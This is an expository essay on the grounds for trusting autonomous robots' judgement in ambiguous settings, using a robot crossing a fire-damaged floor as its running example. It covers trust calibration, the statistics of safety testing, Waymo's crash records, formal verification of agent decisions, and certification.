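# Trusting the expert judgement of autonomous robots in ambiguous environments: grounds, tests and certification

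## What it means to trust a robot's judgement

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Most of those choices follow from a plan or a measurement, but others resemble the decisions of a firefighter or a surgeon, who works from cues when the evidence fits more than one interpretation. Researchers in robotics, safety engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) disagree about what would justify a person in acting on a robot's decision of this kind.

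In a hypothetical rescue, a fire has burned in the basement of a house, and a 50-kilogram four-legged robot stands at the edge of the ground-floor living room. A casualty lies somewhere on the far side. Two rescuers with a stretcher wait behind the robot, and when they carry the casualty back, they will put about 300 kilograms on the same boards. The robot's operator, who is outside, needs to know whether the floor will bear the robot and the rescuers.

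Even trained people can misjudge whether a floor will hold. In August 2006, two firefighters searching a smoke-filled house felt little heat. They struck the tiled floor to test its firmness and took one crawling step forward. The floor collapsed and one of them died. In *Preventing Deaths and Injuries of Fire Fighters Working Above Fire-Damaged Floors* (2009), the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) describes the damage as undetectable from above, although conditions outside the house had suggested a basement fire. Better instruments may not help. In *Examination of the Thermal Conditions of a Wood Floor*, Madrzykowski and Kent (2011) pointed thermal imagers at wood floors from above and saw only small heat signatures while the temperature underneath exceeded 600 °C. The Fire Safety Research Institute (FSRI), in *Improving Fire Safety by Understanding the Fire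 Performance of Engineered Floor Systems*, advises crews to inspect a floor from below when they can, but the robot and the rescuers are above it.

### Known risk and ambiguity

Nobody has tested a hundred floors identical to this one. If engineers had burned that many for the same time and loaded them, and 95 had held, the rescuers would face a known 5 per cent risk of collapse, which they could weigh against the casualty's chances.

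In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, illustrated the difference between known and unknown odds with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. A player wins $100 by drawing the colour she has bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on within either urn, yet they preferred the known urn whether betting on red or on black. No assignment of odds can explain both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg concluded that people were responding to something besides the odds, which he called ambiguity and described as "a quality depending on the amount, type, reliability and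 'unanimity' of information". His evidence was informal (replies to hypothetical bets), and he reported that some eminent theorists went on treating every uncertainty as odds. The paper nonetheless started a large experimental and theoretical literature, which Moscati surveys in *Ellsberg 1961* (2024).

The distinction matters for a robot because a number can hide it. The operator's screen might show "95 per cent" over the living-room floor whether the figure came from a hundred burned floors or from a neural network whose training data included none. Ellsberg also pointed out that ambiguity can be high when information is plentiful, if the pieces conflict. Here the robot's map shows a flat surface and its thermal camera shows a cool one, but smoke is coming from a basement window.

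Ellsberg wrote about ambiguity in the evidence about facts. A working robot also faces ambiguity in its instructions and in the values at stake, and each kind needs a different remedy.

Sensing is the source of ambiguity closest to Ellsberg's. A dark patch on the boards could be a shadow or a hole, and more evidence may settle which. *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain* (Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that gathers such evidence by pressing on footholds. It first computes the forces that the next stride will put on a foothold. The robot then balances on three legs and presses with the fourth, applying each of those forces for a tenth of a second. If the foot sinks more than 3 centimetres, the robot lifts it and tries another spot. Otherwise it also tests four points around the foothold. In a test on a one-metre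 platform of sprung planks, which the robot's map showed as flat and stable, the robot crossed when it probed but got its legs trapped under the planks when it used a controller without probing.

This is progress on the sensing problem, but it doesn't settle the operator's question. The robot pressed with the load of its own stride, so a pass is little evidence that a foothold will support 300 kilograms of people and stretcher. A foothold that passes on the way in may also fail on the way out. The crossings took 6.5 minutes on average, and NIOSH cites laboratory tests in which unprotected engineered wood floors failed in as little as 6 minutes of fire.

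With instructions, the uncertainty is about what someone meant. Suppose an operator says "check the room behind the door", and there are two doors. The robot can ask her which one she meant if the radio works and there is time to wait for a reply, but it can't find out by probing its surroundings.

Ambiguity about values is harder to resolve, because better measurements or a clearer order may not settle it. The robot finds one casualty, conscious and frightened, and hears what may be a second voice further in. Two experienced rescuers with the same information could disagree about whether it should search on or stay with the person it has found. They could also disagree about how much danger to accept for someone who may not be there. On 29 December 2025 a floor collapse seriously injured four firefighters inside an abandoned house in Kansas. According to NIOSH's *Four Career Firefighters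 Injured from a Floor Collapse*, the person who reported the fire had said they did not think anyone was inside.

### Why expert judgement is hard to check

Expert judgement is the kind of decision that trained people make from cues when no complete rule settles the answer. Deciding whether a fire-damaged floor will hold requires such judgement. Time is an unreliable guide because crews seldom know when a fire began, and collapse times in the furnace tests reported in FSRI's *2009 NIST ARRA Appendix B* ranged from 2 minutes 20 seconds to just over 18 minutes. Sagging is also unreliable. In the companion *2009 NIST ARRA Appendix C*, one type of floor sagged less than 6 inches before it fell and another more than 14, and the testers found no support for using sag as a predictor. These cues still carry some information, but nobody has a formula for deciding from them whether a floor will hold,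 so the robot's decision cannot be checked against one.

Waiting to see what happens often doesn't show whether a robot's judgement was right. If the robot judges a floor unsafe and the rescuers go in by a window instead, nobody finds out whether the floor would have held. If the robot judges it safe and they cross without harm, they learn that it held at that moment, but not how close it came to failing. Late or missing feedback also makes it hard to learn good judgement, which is one reason psychologists argue about when to trust intuition.

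Even a prompt and unmistakable result can mislead. In the earlier example, 95 of the hundred floors held. Crossing such a floor to reach a living casualty may well be the right decision, even though the robot will fall through one time in twenty. A robot that approved every floor without looking would still be right 95% of the time. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of how good the robot's judgement was, and rescue work mostly supplies outcomes one at a time.

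### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research on trust in robots starts from a definition in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review of work on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. *Trust in Automation* defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions hold in the burnt house, where the rescuers do not know whether the floor will bear their weight and will fall if it does not.

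Management researchers often use a different definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude instead because they wanted to separate what people feel from what they do. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions become actions only if workload, time and effort allow. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports a continuing lack of consensus on how to define trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), de Souza, Sousa and colleagues reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Ten gave no definition, and six used Lee and See's. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) still builds its model on Lee and See's definition.

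Trust in this sense is a fact about the rescuers, while trustworthiness is the robot's actual fitness for a given task in a given setting. A robot could be trustworthy in judging its own footing but not the stretcher party's. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, says that trustworthiness in one domain does not automatically transfer to another, so the transfer has to be argued for. Devitt also asks whether trustworthiness is anything more than reliability, and considers a rescue dog that digs through an avalanche having never met one before. People value the dog for coping with the unfamiliar, and Devitt treats this adaptability as a higher-order reliability. That seems right for the damaged floor, where hardly any two cases match. But adaptability is harder to measure, because a tester cannot simply repeat the same trial.

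Reliance is the act of following the robot's judgement or handing the decision over to it. People can rely on something they do not trust. Devitt gives the example of a user who accepts a privacy policy she does not trust because she wants the service. Rescuers with fire behind them might likewise follow a robot they distrust because they have no other way out. People can also trust a machine without relying on it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

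Setting the robot's answer against the rescuers' response gives four outcomes.

| | The rescuers follow the robot | The rescuers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot is right** | They cross a sound floor, or keep off a weak one | They give up a usable route, or step onto a floor that then fails |
| **The robot is wrong** | They step onto a floor that fails, or give up a usable route | They keep off a weak floor, or cross a sound one |

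Lee and See call the two kinds of failure misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation fault and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Disuse tends to look like caution, but in the burnt house it can lead to the casualty's death.

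The table sorts single decisions by outcome, which doesn't always show whether the trust was reasonable. Rescuers may reasonably follow a robot with an excellent record on the one day it errs, or get lucky following a bad robot across a sound floor. For the longer view, Lee and See use the term calibration, meaning the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability. Their second measure, resolution, is how finely trust distinguishes one level of capability from another. A rescuer who trusts the robot equally on concrete and on charred timber has poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) treat closing the gap between perceived trust and a robot's true capabilities as the designer's task. Experiments can show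 how well people manage to close this gap.

### What engineers check, and where

Trustworthiness needs evidence, which engineers gather through verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its stated specification, and validation checks that it does what people need in its real setting. The probing robot's specification includes the rule that a foot sinking more than 3 centimetres means collapse. A tester can verify that the robot lifts its foot every time this happens. Medeiros and colleagues chose the 3-centimetre figure after tests on materials that included foam, paper and moving rocks, and validation would check whether it is right for a burnt living room. If it isn't, the robot could pass every verification test and still lead rescuers onto a floor that collapses.

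Certification is a formal decision, by a body with the authority to make it, that a system meets stated requirements, so it can be no better than those requirements. For example, if they cover only whether the robot can judge that a surface will bear its own weight, a stretcher party cannot rely on the certificate when the robot judges that a surface will bear theirs.

Requirements and test results hold for an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the robot is meant to work, such as timber floors with no fire still burning underneath and no more than 300 kilograms crossing at once. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it now meets. It is a particular worry for a learned policy, a rule for acting that comes from data or practice instead of from a programmer. House floors have undergone such a shift.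 Builders began using more engineered wood joists in the early 1990s, and NIOSH cites an estimate that by 2005 more than half of all wood-frame construction used them. These joists are lighter and stiffer than solid timber, and in tests they burned through faster. A robot trained on older houses, like a firefighter who learned the job in them, would have the wrong expectations in a newer house, even though its floors still fit a domain described as "timber floors".

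### Four competing answers

At the living-room door, the robot has judged the floor safe to cross, and the operator has to decide whether to send people over it. Some would have her ask how often the robot has been right about similar floors, and how anyone established that it was. Others think past floors are too weak a guide to a new one, and want the robot's reasoning laid out so that someone who understands burnt timber can find any mistake before anyone steps forward. Others would trust the robot's "yes" mainly on the grounds that it can recognise when a floor is too hard for it to judge, and would then have stopped or called for help. A fourth group would accept none of these grounds while lives depend on the answer. They would let the robot probe, measure and report, and leave the judgement to a human expert.

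## The case for trusting a measured record

The operator outside the burnt house probably can't follow the robot's software, but someone who trusts measured records would say she doesn't need to. Suppose engineers had burned a long series of floors, had the robot judge whether each was safe, and then put 300 kilograms on every floor regardless of its answer. If hardly any of the floors it approved gave way, she would have good reason to send the rescuers across, even if nobody knew how the robot made its judgements.

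People already accept evidence of this kind in medicine. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes a doctor, Slotkin, who compares driverless cars to a medical treatment on trial. He writes that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo".

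A record also has an advantage over an explanation, because an explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Robots can also pool their experience more completely than people can. If a hundred robots run the same software, every robot's trials count towards a shared record, whereas a fire officer's record covers only her own work.

The record has to cover refusals as well as approvals. A robot that rejected every floor would never cause anyone to fall through one, but it would be no use to a casualty.

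### How many floors would be enough

Count as a trial each floor that the robot approves and the engineers then load, and as a failure each approved floor that gives way. Let p be the failure rate that the engineers want to rule out. A robot that really failed at that rate would get through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a run long enough that so bad a robot would rarely complete it. If C is the confidence they want, they need

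(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

They take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − p). That number is negative, so the inequality reverses, and the smallest sufficient n is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need 2,995 approved floors in a row without a collapse. This number is ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.999), or −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, which gives 2,994.2 and is rounded up. At 95% confidence, the number needed is approximately 3 divided by p, where p is the failure rate to be ruled out.

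The 95% means a robot that fails at least once per 1,000 approvals on average would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the robot is good. Even a good robot can fail the test. One that fails once per 2,000 approvals on average, half the failure rate the engineers allow, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

If the engineers are willing to allow one collapse, they need the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one to come to 5% or less:

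(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

With p at 1 in 1,000, the smallest n that satisfies this is 4,742, so a single failure adds 1,747 floors to the test. The engineers have to choose their rule before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 clean trials, see one collapse, and only then extend the test to 4,742. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 approvals then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to about 7.6%.

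Burning 3,000 houses for this test is impractical, and even that number would be enough only if the floors were comparable. Suppose the 2,995 floors were split evenly among six types of construction. Each type would have about 499 trials, and 499 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. An engineer who pools the types can claim the stronger result, but only by assuming that the robot judges them all about equally well. The trials must also be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation can all correlate robot trials, so ten footholds on one platform provide less evidence than one foothold on each of ten platforms.

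### The record of a driverless fleet

Cars have a far longer record than rescue robots. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Driving in America then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. This figure comes from the formula above, with each mile treated as a trial. At the time no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into public use.

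Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since covered almost that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This doesn't settle RAND's question, because RAND's figure was for miles without a fatal crash. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon who studies driverless cars, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion miles.

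Injuries are more common than deaths, and the record on injuries is strong. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash category | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
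| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, the standard kind for counts of rare events. They treat the human rate as known, so they don't account for any error in the human benchmark. To build this benchmark, Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, removes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for the estimated 32% that go unreported.

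Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the mileage and the list of crashes so that others can repeat it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Driverless operators must report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the narrative of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. According to Collision Repair Mag, they counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 75%. The study is a preprint, and the researchers acknowledge that judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective.

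The size of the advantage depends a lot on which crashes one counts. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds there, over a shorter and earlier period. Across all the cities it studied, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

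Some of the safety benefit has nothing to do with how well the cars drive, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when someone was aboard. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as injuries. That is a fair answer for the overall record, but fewer injuries in empty cars are still poor evidence of good judgement.

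Critics also dispute which human drivers the cars should be compared with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Koopman would compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver instead. In July 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported a finding that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The finding came from Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, but the researchers have since retracted that analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The report now calls Waymo's record encouraging but the sample too small, and still argues for professional drivers as the benchmark. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed for that comparison.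 The critics' point is hard to resist for the burnt house, where the alternative to the robot is a trained firefighter and not an average member of the public.

The record is limited evidence of judgement in ambiguous cases. Waymo's cars can ask a remote human for help in unusual situations, so the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and their helpers. Most miles also involve no difficult decision. Waymo argues that at its scale hard situations come up regularly, and that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled them badly. That is reasonable for situations common enough to affect the totals, but it doesn't establish how well the cars handle the rarest ones.

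### Robots that handle objects

Records for robots that grasp and move things are much shorter. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would be equally rare. *Physical AI* points out that even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower limit of 83.2%. A tester needs about 356 trials of each robot to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

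Twenty trials per task is common. *AWLS* (2026), which tests a way of steering a learned policy, ran each method 20 times on each of five tasks. The new method succeeded in 65 of 100 trials and the policy it started from in 45, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Two rival methods succeeded in 51 and 50, and *AWLS* describes its lead over them as only suggestive. It makes no claims about individual tasks, because 20 trials are too few.

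In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a policy first trained on hundreds of tasks would learn a particular task better than a policy trained on that task alone. The team ran about 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Testers did not know which policy was in control. They ran the policies in random order from the same starting arrangement, which they reproduced by matching the scene to an image on a screen. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real-world runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them.

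Across all tasks, the broadly trained policies did better once the team tuned them to the task. The evidence for individual tasks was weaker. Among five long, difficult tasks, such as setting a breakfast table, success rates differed significantly in only two, even with 50 trials each. Scores for partial progress distinguished the policies in four of the five. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) likewise finds that partial scores distinguish policies sooner. Its method lets testers look at results as they arrive and stop early without raising the error rate, which the engineers who extended their floor test could not do. It needs up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-length test. Partial scores help little in a floor test, however, because a robot that gets most of the way across has still failed.

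These experiments are better at ranking policies than at establishing how far to trust one. The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, and warns that making a task easier or harder can shift the absolute rates. But the operator needs to know the absolute rate on floors like the one in front of her.

### Luck

A robot can be right by luck. One that misjudges one floor in ten still has a 12% chance of judging twenty in a row correctly. Defenders of the measured record reply that luck is unlikely to produce a long run of correct judgements. The same robot has practically no chance of judging 2,995 floors in a row correctly, and the formula for n limits how much luck could explain.

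A measured record justifies trust only if the tester doesn't choose which results to report after seeing them. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of robots that move about and handle objects, tested three saved versions of each policy 20 times per task and reported the best result, and it acknowledges that this biases the rates upwards. For example, if three versions all truly succeed 70% of the time, the best of them will score 78.5% on average over 20 trials each. Running the chosen version again on fresh trials removes this bias. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, also recommends that testers write down what counts as success before the run and that someone else do the scoring.

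More trials won't expose every robot with poor judgement. The robot that approves every floor without looking would still be right 95% of the time over a longer record. Its failure shows only when the engineers report separately how many weak floors it caught, which is none. More trials at the test site also won't expose a robot that relies on a cue that accompanies sound floors only at that site.

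### Software updates

A measured record describes the system as it was when tested. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that RAND's calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Robots change often, and small changes can matter. *Physical AI* treats a robot with a new control rate or a different length of sensor history as a different system. After finishing its trials, the Toyota team found an error in how it had prepared the training data. Correcting the error would produce a policy that none of the 1,800 trials had tested.

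Waymo pools its mileage across many software releases. It argues that dividing the miles would leave too few for each release, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic braking. It also relies on separate checks before each release, which become part of a safety case. NetChoice, a technology industry group, sees updates as an advantage and points out that a human driver who speeds through a school zone can't be corrected with one. However, an update that corrects one fault can introduce another.

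How much an update weakens a safety record depends on how quickly the fleet can build a new one. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and drove about 100 million more in the next six months, or some 17 million a month. Human drivers in the same areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Waymo could therefore show with 95% confidence that a new release has a lower rate if its cars drove 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take less than a month. *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, in Skeptic, gives the 2024 national death rate as 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the same test for deaths would take about 252 million miles, or 15 months.

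Beating human drivers is also an easier test than matching the previous release. If an update made serious crashes five times as frequent as Waymo's have been so far, the cars would still have a 46% chance of driving those 14 million miles without one.

A rescue robot will never have as many cases as road testing provides, but its engineers can reuse the ones they have, which road testing does not allow. They can keep the sensor recordings from every floor they burned, run the updated software on them, and check any changed verdicts against whether the floor held. The method fails if the update alters where the robot walks or how hard it presses, because the old recordings would no longer match what the robot would have sensed. The engineers would then have to burn more floors.

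## The case for trusting reasoning that can be inspected

However many burning floors the engineers test the robot on, it will eventually enter one unlike any of them. Some engineers therefore think the operator should rely on the robot's reasoning instead of its past results. If people can read the rules the robot uses to get from its information to its decision, they can work out before deployment what it would do in situations that nobody has staged. They can also find a bad rule that has so far given good results by chance.

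In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use aircraft to show the value of such understanding. A catastrophic failure in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take one aircraft about 115,000 years. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is about even. If the engineers' analysis of the design also gives them 95% confidence that it contains no dangerous fault, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the system is likely to run another 10n hours without failing.

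Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a neural network cannot have this head start. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does well on its examples, but nobody understands the result well enough to explain why it should do well elsewhere. They want near-complete understanding of any component on which safety depends, which they consider infeasible for learned components. Their argument is about justified confidence, and a network could still outperform a program that people understand. The 95% can also be challenged, since it is a subjective estimate of how well the engineers did their work.

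### From sensor readings to a decision

The usual way to make a robot's reasons readable is to separate perceiving from deciding. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes such a design for robots in places like nuclear waste stores. Learned software does narrow jobs such as recognising objects in camera images. Other software translates the results into logical statements, such as "the floor is unsafe". A decision layer uses these statements to choose a plan that people wrote in advance, and follows it until new information triggers a different one.

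The decision layer is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a model that *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) found to be prevalent in the research it surveyed. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. All three are entries in a program's memory, and using these terms does not imply that the program has a mind.

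At the burnt house, the robot's goal might be to reach the casualty. One of its plans might be to form the intention to cross the room if a casualty is beyond it and the robot does not believe the floor is unsafe. An engineer can read that plan and object to it, which she can't do with a neural network's billion weights.

However, information can get lost on the way to the decision layer. Suppose the network scores a floor's danger from 0 to 1, and the software records "unsafe" for anything above 0.5. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 then produce the same belief, and nothing in the decision layer shows that the floor with the lower score was only just over the threshold.

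### Checking every choice

Besides reading the plans, engineers can use model checking, which automatically searches every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach to see whether a stated property holds in all of them. For some BDI agents, a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) applies this search to the code that the robot will actually run.

The outside world has too many states to search, and checking that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the fire and the floor. Dennis and colleagues instead check properties of the agent's own beliefs and choices. The checker feeds the agent every combination of perceptions it could receive, so the engineers don't have to predict how the world will behave.

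With I for "the agent intends", the property for the damaged floor is

□(B unsafe → ¬I cross).

In words, if the robot believes the floor unsafe, it never intends to cross.

A toy agent has three yes-or-no inputs: whether the floor looks unsafe, whether there is a casualty beyond it, and whether the operator has ordered the robot across. One plan forms the intention to cross if there is a casualty and the robot does not believe the floor unsafe. Another forms it whenever the operator gives the order. The checker tries all eight combinations and finds two failures, both when the operator orders the robot across a floor it believes unsafe. The programmer adds the same floor condition to the second plan, and all eight combinations pass.

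The search then covers sequences of two successive moments. There are 64 of them, and 12 still violate the property. In each of the 12, the robot forms the intention to cross while the floor looks sound and keeps it when the floor starts to look unsafe. A tester who tried only unchanging scenes would miss this fault. The programmer fixes it by adding a rule that cancels the intention in the same step as the new belief arrives. What this agent does next depends only on its three inputs and on whether it already intends to cross, so it has at most 16 states. Checking them all shows that the property holds for sequences of any length.

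No number of burned floors could establish that. Software updates also become easier, because engineers who change a plan can repeat the check without burning anything. But the search grows quickly as inputs are added. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give more than a million combinations at each moment, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that the number of states can become intractably large.

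Engineers can also prove the wrong property. The property above doesn't cover a robot that has formed no belief about the floor, which is likely when the cues conflict, and the first plan would send such a robot across. A stricter property, □(I cross → B safe), allows the robot to cross only if it believes the floor is safe. A robot that never crosses anything satisfies both properties, so the engineers need a third, which requires it to cross eventually if it believes that the floor is safe and that a casualty lies beyond. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* about an air traffic system that could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft.

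These proofs do not establish that the robot's belief is true. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. If the perception software mistakes a hole for a shadow, the robot can believe the floor is safe, cross it and fall through without violating any of the proven properties.

### Rules, and when to break them

Fisher and colleagues, building on earlier work by Fisher, Dennis and Webster, propose a certification framework that divides an autonomous system into three layers. A reactions layer handles low-level control, as an autopilot does. A rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. A principles layer deals with situations the rules did not anticipate, in which the system may have to break a rule. In the burnt house, the reactions layer would keep the robot balanced on the boards, and the rules layer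 would keep it off floors it believes unsafe. If fire had cut off every other way out, the principles layer would decide whether to cross such a floor.

Being able to read a system's reasons is especially useful when it breaks a rule. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong limit stored with one that speeds because speeding seems the only way to avoid an accident. A certifier who saw only the speed could not tell the two cases apart.

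One way to choose which properties to check is to start from how regulators license people who do the same job. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes how researchers used AJPF to show that an agent flying a pilotless aircraft met requirements for human pilots. Some parts of a human licence don't carry over. A written exam is poor evidence about software that can memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Examiners also assume that people have common sense and want to stay alive, so regulators would have to spell out what they expect of a machine.

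Aviation has a rulebook, but firefighters have no complete set of rules for judging a burnt floor, and Fisher and colleagues reported that even existing written standards could not yet be turned into specifications that a tool can check. Values are even harder to check. If programmers decide that the robot should always stay with a conscious casualty when it hears a possible second voice, a model checker can confirm that it does so, but not that they chose the right priority. Fisher and colleagues leave what makes a decision good outside their framework.

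Experts can sometimes write down part of what they know. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes DAISY, a prototype robot-assisted system for hospital emergency departments. DAISY applies rules specified by clinicians to vital signs and reported symptoms, then suggests diagnoses and investigations, and a clinician makes the final judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of such collections of rules. They recall the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which fell out of use partly because rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together.

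### A robot that catches space debris

The workshop report also describes how engineers applied several of these methods to one robot, a spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper. It has to find a good place to grasp a piece of debris, take hold of it and pull it closer without a collision. The grasping system already existed when the engineers began verifying it.

The engineers first modelled the system's hardware and software in AADL, a language for describing how a system's components fit together. They then wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that turns restricted English into precise statements about what must happen and when. These covered the quality of the camera's three-dimensional data, the choice of grasping point, collisions, and the place and force of contact. The engineers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify the system without running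 it, and ROSMonitoring to check its behaviour as it ran, in simulation and on a physical test rig.

The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, which is weaker evidence that they would detect faults nobody had thought of. The physical tests also showed that requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of real hardware. This is a good reason to combine the methods, since a proof about a model can't show that the model is wrong. One requirement was that the robot choose the optimal grasping point, which engineers can check only if they can define "optimal".

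### Whether a stated reason is the real one

A robot's explanation helps an inspector only if the reasons in it actually produced the decision. In the design of Luckcuck and colleagues, a component called the explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs that came from them and the event that triggered each plan. If a rover in a nuclear store heads for waypoint C instead of waypoint B, its operator can ask why, and the explainer gives as the reason the stored belief that an obstacle blocks the way to B. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a point too close to a waste drum. The explainer then has the agent evaluate the instruction to go there, without carrying it out, and reports what ruled it out. Luckcuck and colleagues had proposed this design but not yet built it.

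The same store of beliefs and triggers could serve as a decision recorder. Luckcuck and colleagues liken their design to the "ethical black box", a proposed robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Robohub's *Trustworthy robots* (2022) reports that Anouk van Maris, at the University of the West of England, was developing one to generate explanations of a robot's decisions. After a floor collapse, investigators could use the recording to find out whether the robot had believed the floor was sound, which would be a fault in perception, or had believed it was unsafe and crossed anyway, which would be a fault in its plans.

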